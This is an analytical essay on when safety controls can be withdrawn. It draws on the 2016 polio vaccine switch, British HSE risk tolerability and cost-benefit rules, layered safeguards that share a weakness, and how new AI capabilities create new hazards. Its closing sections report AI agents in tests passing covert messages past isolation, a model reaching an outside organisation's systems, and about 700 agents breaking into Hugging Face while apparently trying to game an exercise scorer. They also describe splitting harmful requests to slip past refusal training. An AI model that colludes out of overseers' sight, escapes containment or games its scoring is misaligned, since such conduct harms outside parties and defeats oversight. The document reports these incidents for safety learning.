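The vaccine works well because its live viruses multiply in a child's gut, which builds immunity there and limits later infection and spread. They also mutate as they multiply, and occasionally one regains the ability to paralyse. According to *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* (Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues, 2018), the vaccine directly causes paralysis about once or twice per million people vaccinated and starts an outbreak of vaccine-derived polio about once per 500 million. In such an outbreak, the mutated virus spreads from person to person like the wild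 one.

Once wild type 2 poliovirus had gone, the vaccine was the only cause of type 2 paralysis, and leaving this control in place was harming children every year. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) is the partnership of WHO, UNICEF and other bodies that runs the campaign. Its *OPV Cessation* reports that the type 2 component caused over 90 per cent of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks and up to 38 per cent of the cases that the vaccine caused directly.

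The alternative was inactivated vaccine, an injection of killed virus that cannot cause polio. Like the oral vaccine, it protects a child from paralysis, but it does much less to stop the virus multiplying in the gut, so a vaccinated child could still pass the virus to others.

### Changing vaccines in 155 countries and territories

WHO's immunisation advisers recommended that all countries stop using type 2 vaccine together rather than gradually, in the season when polio spreads least in the tropics. If one country stopped while its neighbour continued, the neighbour's vaccine virus could cross the border and infect children born since the change. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) describes how countries made the switch.

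Each of the 155 countries and territories using the three-type polio vaccine chose a day between 17 April and 1 May 2016 to replace it with one containing only types 1 and 3. Each then had two weeks to remove the old vaccine from clinics and confirm that it was gone. Health services had been using about 2 billion doses a year, and nobody compensated them for the doses they threw away. All 155 had stopped using the old vaccine by 12 May.

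The planners had set conditions for going ahead. In 2023 GPEI commissioned two polio specialists to find out what had gone wrong. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, compared the main conditions with what happened:

| Condition | Outcome | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Certified in September 2015 | Yes |
| Enough of the new oral vaccine, licensed everywhere | No shortages | Yes |
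| All countries stop using the old vaccine together | A few finished in May | Yes |
| No vaccine-derived type 2 virus circulating for six months or more | Report on 28 April 2016 of such virus in Borno, Nigeria | No |
| At least one dose of inactivated vaccine in every country's schedule | About half the necessary doses available | No |
| Emergency stock of type 2 oral vaccine | 519 million doses instead of 750 million | No |
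| Capacity to stop outbreaks | Too little vaccine for the planned campaigns | No |
| Surveillance that finds type 2 virus | Seven outbreaks spreading undetected | No |
| Old vaccine destroyed within three months | Several countries still had some | No |

Molodecky and Sutter are inconsistent about the Borno virus, since their main text says the condition was largely met. The report came 11 days after the changeover began, so it could hardly have stopped the changeover. The planners already knew in 2015 about the shortage of inactivated vaccine, but they went ahead.

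The timetable made postponement difficult. The planners had meant to decide in October 2015, after checking for persistent vaccine-derived virus in the preceding months. If they found any, they would wait until at least April 2017. But countries needed a year to prepare, so in April 2015 WHO's advisers told them to plan firmly for 2016. In October the advisers would consider a delay only if they judged the risk of continued spread to be high. Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it was also unclear what would happen if somebody found persistent virus between October and April.

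The undetected outbreaks show how hard it is to confirm that polio has gone. Type 2 virus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects. If infections are independent, the chance that the first 1,000 cause no paralysis is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

Doctors who look for paralysis would therefore probably miss an outbreak that infected 1,000 children. Sewage tests can detect an outbreak earlier, but only where somebody takes samples. One outbreak in the Philippines probably began in March 2014, and nobody detected it until June 2019.

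### Good early figures and a late verdict

The first measurements were encouraging. Blake and colleagues found type 2 vaccine virus in 3.9 per cent of stool samples at the time of the switch and 0.16 per cent two months later. In sewage samples from four high-risk countries, the proportion fell from 71 to 13 per cent. But by August 2017 vaccine-derived type 2 virus had paralysed 36 people, 27 of them in Syria. Blake and colleagues thought the results supported eventually withdrawing the remaining oral vaccine, provided that immunity and surveillance stayed strong.

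These figures mainly showed that the vaccine virus had disappeared, which was bound to happen once most countries stopped giving it to children. The greater hazard was vaccine-derived virus spreading among a growing number of children without gut immunity. Blake and colleagues did warn that health services had to stop the remaining outbreaks before that number became large.

In the third year after the switch there were 84 cases in seven countries. There were 544 in 21 countries in the fourth year, and more than 1,000 in 24 countries in the fifth. If growth was steady between the third and fourth years, cases doubled about every four and a half months. From the fourth year, news of many cases took over three months to reach GPEI's headquarters. At that rate of growth, cases would have risen by about 60 per cent in three months.

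Molodecky and Sutter called the switch a failure. In the eight years after it, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries from January 2010 to April 2016. GPEI spent over $1.8 billion on outbreak response in those eight years. Molodecky and Sutter describe the increase in cases as tenfold, but the second period was longer. Cases per year rose about eightfold, from 50 to just over 400.

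A fair comparison also has to include the harm from keeping the old vaccine, which directly caused 200 to 400 cases of paralysis a year. If type 2 caused 38 per cent of them, the upper limit that GPEI gives, the vaccine would have directly caused 600 to 1,200 type 2 cases over eight years. Outbreaks at the earlier rate would have added another 400. Keeping the vaccine might therefore have paralysed 1,000 to 1,600 people. Two to three times that many cases followed the switch.

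This estimate is rough. Emergency campaigns kept using type 2 oral vaccine after 2016 and probably caused some paralysis directly, which would make the switch look worse. Outbreaks might also have become more common if the old vaccine had been kept, because preventive campaigns were declining, which would make the switch look better. But keeping the vaccine would clearly have caused some harm.

### Why the outbreaks did not stop

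Molodecky and Sutter mostly blame GPEI's failure to stop outbreaks. They expected some virus to appear after the switch however well countries prepared. Pakistan and Syria stopped their early outbreaks with large campaigns, while Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not.

To stop an outbreak, health workers had to use oral vaccine containing live type 2 virus, because the injected vaccine does too little to prevent spread. The outbreak ended if they reached nearly every child, but if they missed many, the vaccine virus could spread among those children and start another outbreak. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 separate vaccine-derived strains in eight years, and 22 of them came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country.

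Campaigns were often too small or too late. In the critical fourth year, 42 per cent of detections were in provinces that recent campaigns had left out, and 44 per cent waited more than three months for the next campaign. Poor work within the vaccinated provinces accounted for 26 per cent. (Some detections fall into two of these groups.)

Vaccine shortages were partly responsible. The planners had assumed three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk because strict containment rules now applied to the virus. GPEI used about 110 million doses in both the third and fourth years, although cases had risen more than sixfold. Some countries also delayed campaigns to wait for a new oral vaccine, nOPV2, whose virus is less likely to regain its strength. By May 2024, even nOPV2 had given rise to at least 15 outbreak strains, which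 had caused 94 cases.

Old vaccine left in clinics probably mattered much less. GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*, an April 2024 draft of the evaluation's table, had marked it as a key cause of the failure. The final analysis found that nearly all new strains appeared where health workers had recently and deliberately used type 2 vaccine, and linked only one outbreak to leftover stock.

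Inactivated vaccine worked as well as the planners could reasonably expect. Egypt, where over 95 per cent of children receive their routine vaccines, found type 2 virus in its sewage between 2020 and 2022 but had no cases of paralysis. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, with routine coverage as low as 38 per cent, had more than 700 cases of paralysis.

GPEI accepted that it had carried out the protective measures badly, but maintained that the decision to switch was based on the best evidence available. The decision and its execution were not that separate, because the capacity to stop outbreaks was itself a condition for the switch, and the planners went ahead without it. Pakistan, one of the countries most practiced at running polio campaigns, needed about two years to end a later outbreak that it shared with Afghanistan. The plan depended on weaker health services doing better than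 that, which made it a poor plan even if withdrawing the vaccine was right in principle.

The plan also had no definition of failure, no benchmarks for judging the switch, no date for a formal review and no fallback. A GPEI team monitored the risks, but the full evaluation began only in 2023. By the time the failure was obvious, the containment rules had made it difficult to bring back the old vaccine. A trigger based on six months of continued spread would probably have taken effect within two years, because the outbreaks in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were continuing while the worldwide total still looked small.

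### Conditions for the next withdrawal

GPEI still intends to withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3. Another failure could be worse, because type 1 virus paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2. Doctors would notice an outbreak sooner, but it would paralyse far more children if it could not be stopped.

Molodecky and Sutter propose two triggers for starting this withdrawal. The commission that certified the end of wild type 2 must confirm that all wild poliovirus is gone, and no vaccine-derived virus of any type may have been circulating for more than six months. They add ten prerequisites covering vaccine supply, immunity, routine vaccination and surveillance. For example, GPEI should hold enough vaccine for a worst-case outbreak and keep buying it for more than five years after the withdrawal, with that period starting again after each outbreak.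 They also want progress reviews every three months and a final judgment of success or failure after two years.

They also suggest considering a withdrawal by region, with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific stopping first, then South-East Asia, and finally the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. Vaccine virus could then travel from countries still using the oral vaccine to those that had stopped, which is the danger that led planners to synchronise the 2016 switch. The danger is smaller where sanitation is good and nearly every child has had the injected, inactivated vaccine, which is already the only one used in many richer countries. If withdrawal failed even in such places, that would be a clear warning to stop, but early success would be weak evidence about the Congo or northern Nigeria.

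### What the polio programme has decided since

GPEI has taken up the idea of withdrawing oral vaccine in stages. In March 2025 WHO's advisers endorsed a method for deciding which countries could stop using it before the worldwide withdrawal. GPEI's *The Readiness Tool* (2026) rates each country's readiness as high, medium or low. A country cannot be rated high if, for example, more than 60 in 1,000 of its children die before the age of five, or if it has had four or more vaccine-derived type 2 cases since the 2016 switch. To be rated high, it must also have given over 90 per cent of its infants three doses of the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which indicates how well routine vaccination works. At least one of its neighbours must have stopped using oral vaccine, so that the country isn't surrounded by live vaccine virus.

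By August 2026 only 11 of the 121 countries in the assessment were rated high. Most of the 11 are small, such as Grenada and Cabo Verde, but they include Russia and Uzbekistan. India and China are rated low. Even a country rated high has to show that it can detect and stop an outbreak, and give children at least three doses of inactivated vaccine.

This approach is much more cautious than a single date for everyone. However, the tool describes a change as safe if a "low number" of polio cases may occur afterward, without giving a figure, and it sets no condition for returning to oral vaccine. GPEI says WHO's advisers have endorsed new triggers for the worldwide withdrawal, but countries that stop early also need a trigger for reinstating the vaccine.

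The worldwide withdrawal is still some years away. GPEI's draft strategy, *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2026), lists ending the use of oral vaccine in routine programmes as an objective and sets out a phased plan for the years after eradication. The current targets are to interrupt the spread of wild type 1 virus in 2026 and to stop vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks by 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Certification would come after that. Molodecky and Sutter estimated in 2024 that meeting their conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort. The international emergency WHO declared over polio in 2014 was still in force after the committee met in May 2026, according to GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status*.

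Vaccine supply has improved, with WHO approving another nOPV2 vaccine for purchase by UN agencies in February 2026 (Reuters, *WHO prequalifies new polio vaccine to boost global outbreak response*). Funding is less certain. Donors pledged $1.9 billion in December 2025, but GPEI's board had already approved a reduced budget of $786 million for 2026 (GPEI, *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)*, 2025). Cuts are especially dangerous at this stage because a withdrawal depends most on surveillance and outbreak teams when there are few cases to justify paying for them.

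### A checklist for withdrawal

The smallpox and polio cases suggest the following checks for anyone planning to withdraw a control:

1. Write down each protection the control gives, including any against other hazards, and state what will replace it or why nobody needs it.
2. Estimate how long the hazard could persist unseen in the places with the weakest surveillance, and wait at least that long before declaring it gone.
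3. Compare the harm from withdrawing the control with the harm from keeping it, over the same period.
4. For each condition that must be met, decide in advance who can postpone the withdrawal if it isn't, and until what date they can do so.
5. Keep enough stock for the worst plausible failure, and keep a manufacturer able to produce more.
6. Begin where the hazard's return would do least harm, but check whether neighbours who keep the control could reintroduce the hazard.
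7. Set a reinstatement trigger low enough to allow for delays in reporting, and give a named person the authority and money to act on it.
8. Fund surveillance for a fixed period after the last case, and include any related hazard that the old control also held back.

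## Managing a risk that will not go away

Some controls have no end date because people want to continue the activity that creates the hazard. A carton factory will always store flammable card. A company whose AI agent reads strangers' emails will face the risk of prompt injection for as long as nobody can make a language model reliably separate data from instructions. Such organisations have to decide how much risk to accept, and then keep it from growing even if nothing goes wrong for years.

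### How much risk is tolerable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has put numbers on this decision. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Those in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually press for further action to reduce them. In the middle, tolerable region, people put up with a risk for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding that someone has assessed the risk properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

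| Boundary | Risk of death for one person, per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for the public above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both below | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In a town of 100,000 people, a risk at the public limit would kill ten people a year on average, and a risk at the broadly acceptable level would kill one person every ten years. HSE compares the broadly acceptable level with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

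The upper limits rarely affect decisions because actual risks are usually well below them. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in British construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. HSE set the limits with the most difficult activities in mind and calls them guidelines.

The average risk can also be low while some people face a higher one. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk.

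### Weighing cost against risk

Most risks that organisations manage are in the middle region, where they must decide when to stop spending money on safety. In Britain, the Court of Appeal set the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when there is a "gross disproportion" between them (quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expresses the test as two questions in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*: what more could the organisation do, and why shouldn't it do it? ONR does not consider whether the organisation can afford the measure.

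An organisation can also do the test as arithmetic. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the organisation divides the cost of a measure by its benefit, and need not adopt the measure if the result is greater than a "disproportion factor". HSE has never fixed this factor, but its guidance for inspectors of major hazards, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, suggests 1 or 2 for risks that are nearly broadly acceptable and at least 10 for those that are nearly unacceptable.

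Suppose a factory spends £200,000 a year on a control that lowers the yearly chance of one death by 1 in 10,000. It values preventing a death at £2 million. (HSE used about £1 million in 2001. The figure is for comparing safety measures and does not represent what a court or a family would say a particular life was worth.) The yearly benefit is

£2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = £200

or £2,000 with a tenfold weighting. The factory is spending money at a rate of £2 billion for each death prevented, and could almost certainly protect people better by spending it on another hazard. On this reasoning the control may go, although the risk is not zero.

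HSE expects organisations to check whether errors in their estimates would change the conclusion, because estimates of how often an accident happens can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In this example, the control's weighted benefit would match its cost only if it lowered the yearly chance of a death by 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the estimate. Even a tenfold error would therefore not change the conclusion.

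The factory may still have to keep the control. HSE tells its inspectors that relaxing existing controls will be exceptional. Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or a large fall in the number of people at risk. An organisation also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid a specific legal duty, or to drop recognised good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. If the £200,000 pays for machine guards that good practice requires, the factory must keep them, even on a machine that runs for ten minutes a week, but it has a strong case for ending an extra precaution that it added on its own initiative.

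The word "gross" is disputed. In a later case, *Quantum v Baker*, a judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law, which requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review for the prime minister, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed risk aversion for some of the cost and delay in the nuclear industry. It recommended changing the legal test to what is proportionate, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The government said it was taking forward all the taskforce's recommendations and expected to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

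The change would make no difference to the £200,000 control, whose cost is out of proportion under any interpretation. It would let organisations decline more of the measures that cost between one and ten times their estimated benefit, some of which are probably poor value. But if the estimated risk of a rare accident could be wrong by a factor of ten, a measure that seems to cost three times its benefit may well be worth having. The extra weighting is easiest to defend for rare disasters and hardest for common accidents whose frequency is well known.

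### When the harm is catastrophic or the odds are unknown

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the total value of preventing those deaths and injuries by the annual chance and by 25 years gives a benefit of only £9,283 for eliminating the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

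That is a small sum for preventing a disaster, and it depends almost entirely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. The plant's own record can't confirm the estimate, because even if the true rate were ten times higher, the plant would have a 99.75 per cent chance of running for 25 years without an explosion. At that higher rate, the company should be willing to spend about £930,000.

HSE therefore adds a separate limit for disasters. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, even if a cost-benefit analysis favours accepting it. HSE derived this limit from the risk that ministers accepted, after improvements, at the industrial installations on Canvey Island in the Thames. It warns that the limit may not be valid for very different disasters, such as a burst dam, so there is little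 basis for applying it to AI.

The method fails when nobody can estimate the probability. Suppose that an AI system might help someone start an epidemic that would kill a million people, and that experts put the chance anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected number of deaths is between 1 and 1,000 a year, and preventing them is worth between £2 million and £2 billion. A safeguard that costs £100 million a year could cost a twentieth of its benefit or fifty times its benefit. A disproportion factor of 10 raises both ends of the range but does not narrow it.

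In such cases HSE applies the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur. Officials develop a credible scenario and choose controls as though it were true. For example, they assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. HSE gives only some weight to a long and thorough search that finds no evidence of risk.

This makes a decision possible, but the decision then depends heavily on who chooses the scenario. HSE allows anything from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, and someone who always chose the worst case possible could justify banning almost anything. Precaution also can't help with a hazard that nobody has foreseen, such as prompt injection before 2022, and HSE expects organisations to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

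### Layers that fail together

Organisations that cannot remove a hazard usually use several controls to manage it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, reports that its members typically combine several safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that inspect requests and answers, and check the identity of users who want access to sensitive abilities.

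Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one weakness that all three share. Out of every 100 attacks, five exploit that weakness and get past every layer. Each layer also misses five of the other 95 for reasons of its own, but all three rarely miss the same one. The total share that gets through is

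0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)³ ≈ 0.0501

About 5 per cent of attacks now succeed, fifty times as many as before, although each layer performs as well as it did when tested alone. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Removing the shared weakness would cut the success rate to about 0.01 per cent.

Weaknesses shared by several safety layers are easy to overlook. The igniters in some American reactors were a separate layer from the cooling systems, but a long power cut could disable both. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can get around refusal training by splitting a harmful request into steps. If the request and answer filters also examine one message at a time, a series of innocent-looking questions may get past all three layers for the same reason. An identity check can also fail, but usually for a different reason, so it may add more protection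 than another text filter, even one that catches more attacks when tested alone.

The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguards are weak, while combined tests can expose weaknesses they share and problems between parts that each work correctly. Of 10,000 attacks sent through the three layers in the example, testers would expect about 10 to get through if the layers were independent and about 500 if they shared the weakness. The test reveals a shared weakness only if some of the attacks exploit it, so testers need to vary their methods as real attackers would.

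An extra layer can also bring risks of its own, which ONR expects nuclear operators to consider. For example, it may activate when nothing is wrong.

### How controls decay when nothing goes wrong

The carton factory protects its storeroom with sprinklers, which depend on an electric pump. Suppose that the pump fails on average once every ten years and that nobody can tell without testing it, because it runs only in a fire. A fault lasts, on average, for half the time between two tests. If a fitter tests the pump every T years and repairs any fault at once, the share of time for which the pump is out of action is roughly

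T / (2 × 10)

The pump is out of action about 0.4 per cent of the time with monthly tests and about 5 per cent with yearly tests. If nobody tests it, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing within ten years.

Suppose also that a serious fire starts once in 50 years. A manager who replaces monthly tests with yearly ones saves eleven tests a year. The chance of a fire starting while the pump is broken rises from about 1 in 12,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, but the manager could easily spend a career at the factory without seeing this happen.

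Years without a fire then make the cut look sensible, which makes the next one easier. People who remember the last fire retire, and new staff stack card so high that it blocks the sprinklers. One overworked fitter may be responsible for the pump, the alarms and the fire doors, so all three layers can deteriorate at once.

The factory can't predict this from accident figures, so it has to check the control itself. It should first name one person as the control's owner, with the money to repair it and the authority to close the storeroom if it fails. An inspector then looks for changes around the control, such as the stacked card. A tester runs the pump and measures the flow of water to confirm that the control works, rather than relying on a panel that shows "ready".

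Staff also need to report incidents that did no harm. If sprinklers put out three small fires in a year, the control worked, but fires are starting far more often than the factory assumed. HSE warns that records covering a short period may leave out typical accidents, while those covering a long one may include accidents that developed differently from those the factory now faces.

Finally, the factory should set a date to review the risk, even if nothing has happened by then. British regulators treat the duty to reduce risk as continuing, partly because technology changes what is reasonable. If the price of the £200,000 control fell to £1,000 a year, the factory would probably have to adopt it, even if it was right to reject it before. The factory can also use the review to remove tests that no longer check anything.

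AI safeguards need the same work, but they can fail faster than a pump. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusal training. A company that customises a model should therefore retest the safeguards after each round of training and at fixed intervals.

### Who may accept the risk

Under the European Union's AI Act, the residual risk of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for selecting job applicants, must be one that its provider judges acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 9(5) requires this judgement for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The judgement must cover the system's intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee.

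The second part of the duty matters because small risks add up. If a system has 20 separate hazards and each gives a person a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year, each is at HSE's broadly acceptable boundary, but the combined risk of death is about 1 in 50,000 a year.

The Act does not fully settle how a provider should decide which risks are acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the established practice is to set the criteria during planning, before analysing the risk. A provider that sets them after seeing its test results can choose a threshold that its system already meets. Ziosi and colleagues also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems, so even a sincere judgement may miss important hazards.

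Van Lier and colleagues try to supply the missing criteria. They focus mainly on robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They argue that nobody can make such a robot's behaviour match human values completely, because people disagree about values and change their minds, and designers can't foresee everything the robot will learn. They therefore propose three conditions for deciding when the remaining failures are acceptable.

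The risk must first be limited, judged by its probability and severity, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone could reverse the harm. The decision to tolerate it must also be justified publicly, taking account of who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Finally, the judgement must stay open to revision. For example, a playground may have been safe when it was built, but children now burn themselves on the equipment because summers are hotter.

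The second condition adds most to the British approach. When the recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, the company hires faster, but applicants suffer from the model's mistakes, often without knowing that a model was involved. A low error rate does not show that the company was entitled to accept this risk on their behalf. The company would have a better claim if it told applicants about the model and let them ask for a person to check the result. Van Lier and colleagues also warn, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, that people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or a realistic alternative.

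Feakins, Habli and Morgan, by contrast, leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the risk. That works well enough when the same organisation would suffer the harm, but less well when strangers would. HSE's stricter limit for the public gives them some protection, but it covers only deaths.

The three conditions are harder to apply than a numerical limit. Van Lier and colleagues do not say how much harm is too much, or what happens if the company finds its justification convincing and the public does not. They write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic harm acceptable. This is more plausible as a warning that a low probability is not sufficient by itself, because a rule that no probability is low enough would rule out many chemical plants that HSE permits. Regulators would still need numerical limits where they can estimate the risk, because without them a company could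 offer a justification for almost anything.

### Deciding not to use the system

If no available control makes the risk tolerable, the remaining option is to give up the activity. HSE cites relatively few such bans. Britain banned the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent cause of cancer and passes easily into the air, which makes exposure very hard to control. It also prohibits pottery glazes that contain readily soluble lead. Modern factories could control both hazards better than older ones, but HSE keeps the bans because industry has good alternatives and the effort of controlling the risk would be disproportionate.

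For AI, van Lier and colleagues list not deploying the system as one response when a developer cannot credibly limit the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes developers testing their safeguards and then deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. This decision has little value unless the developer is willing to stop training or withhold the model.

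A company that buys an AI system often has options short of full use. As with prompt injection, it can restrict what the system can do, for example by letting a model score CVs but not reject anyone. Van Lier and colleagues similarly suggest introducing robots in stages, and in public settings before private ones, so that people can stop or change the plan when new risks appear.

Refusing to use a system can also cause harm. HSE points out that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. A hospital that rejects an AI system for reading scans still relies on doctors who miss some tumours, so it should compare the system's errors with theirs. The case for refusal is strongest when a safer method already does the job, as with lead-free glazes. It is hardest to judge fairly when the developer would lose revenue by refusing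 and other people would suffer the harm. This is a good reason to give someone who does not profit from the release the power to stop it.

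## Why new capability keeps producing new incidents

In the nineteenth century people lit their homes with candles, oil lamps and gas, and one overturned candle or lamp could burn down a district. Electric light removed the flame, but at first it made fires more likely. In *No silver bullet* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford blames shoddy products, fittings and wiring. Fire insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories, whose label on electrical goods became a valued mark of quality. According to Crawford, arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances.

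He gives no figures for the early increase. It happened because electric light replaced one household hazard with another, and the precautions people had learned for candles did not protect them against a bad joint in a wire. AI developers face the same problem more often because they keep adding abilities to their systems.

### Five ways that new abilities undo safety work

Sometimes a new ability creates a new hazard. Nobody could hijack a language model through a stranger's email until developers let models read email. More recently, OpenAI has trained models to divide a job among several agents, which exchange information through a dedicated tool. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rare cases during training in which agents without that tool found other ways to pass messages. OpenAI believes they generalised from their training with the tool. Developers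 needed no control against agents pooling their discoveries as long as each agent worked alone.

A new ability can also invalidate an assumption behind an earlier decision that a hazard was closed or its risk acceptable. Medieval towns made people cover their fires at night, which protects only against fires that start from a flame somebody lit. Faulty electrical wiring can start one inside a wall while everyone is asleep. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, used to let agents reach the open internet while it measured their hacking skills, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. As at Three Mile Island, the people in charge did not learn that their assumption had failed until something went wrong.

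Some systems have few safeguards because their developers think them too weak to do harm. Researchers call this an inability argument. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how developers relied on it, reasoning that a model that did badly in a biology test could hardly help anyone make a biological weapon. The tests soon became too easy. One set of laboratory questions came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75 per cent on part of it, close to the 79 per cent or so that human experts achieved. When a model scores this high, its developer needs a different argument for its safety, even though the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

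Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research predicted at the time that inability arguments would fail within a year. He was about right for hacking. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organisation's real systems during a test. A model can be good at hacking and still be poor at virology, so each inability argument has to be checked separately. The failure of one is unusually disruptive because the developer may have relied on it instead of a whole set of controls, and suddenly needs all of them. Transformer describes one way to test such controls, in which human testers devise strategies for a model that is trying to defeat its safeguards and then see whether the model can carry them out.

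Wider use produces more incidents even if the system becomes safer. Suppose an agent carries out 1 million tasks a year and causes one incident per 100,000 tasks, or ten a year. The developer then halves the incident rate while use grows eightfold:

8 × ½ = 4

There are now 40 incidents a year, up from ten. The developer is right that each task is twice as safe, but the public still faces four times as many incidents because the number of tasks has grown eightfold. To keep the total at ten, the developer would have had to cut the incident rate per task to an eighth of its original level.

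Finally, a new control can create a new hazard. OpenAI wanted agents under test to install software without contacting the public internet, so it gave them an internal package store. That store was connected to the internet, and it became the agents' main way out. Safety testing as a whole has the same problem, because testers switch off safeguards that protect the public from the released version in order to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. The most serious AI incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during such tests.

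### Why the list of open hazards does not empty

People often expect a long safety effort to reach an end, with each solved problem leaving one fewer. That holds only if problems stop arriving. Suppose that 12 new hazards appear each year and engineers take an average of six months to close each one. The number open at any time is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each stays open:

12 per year × 0.5 years = 6

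After ten years, the engineers have closed about 114 of the 120 hazards that appeared. Even if every closure is sound and permanent, about six hazards are still open. Closing each hazard in three months would leave only three open, but the number would never reach zero.

New hazards may also be arriving faster. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had unusual access to internal data, though its staff disagreed on some points and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. Nobody has measured whether hazards arrive in proportion to capability gains. If they did, the engineers in the example would face 24 new hazards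 a year and have to close each in three months to keep the number of open hazards at six.

A set of controls stops needing additions only if several things stop changing at once. The system must gain no new abilities. Its owner must not connect it to new tools, give it new kinds of work or greatly expand its use. Attackers must find no new way in, or the system must be so limited that a new way in gains them nothing. The controls must also be old enough for their own hazards to have come to light. Cinemas came close to this once they had changed to acetate safety film, because its flammability does not increase.

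A company can approximate those conditions by keeping one version of a model and giving it a narrow job. If the model can only sort invoices into five folders, an attacker who finds a new trick can at worst get an invoice misfiled. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this while it sells each new version on capabilities the last one lacked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated by posting more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between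 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's working systems and copied some private data.

The agents were trying to cheat in their exercises, many of which were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93 per cent of the exercises mentioned on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI emphasises the agents' attempts to look up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each exercise in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

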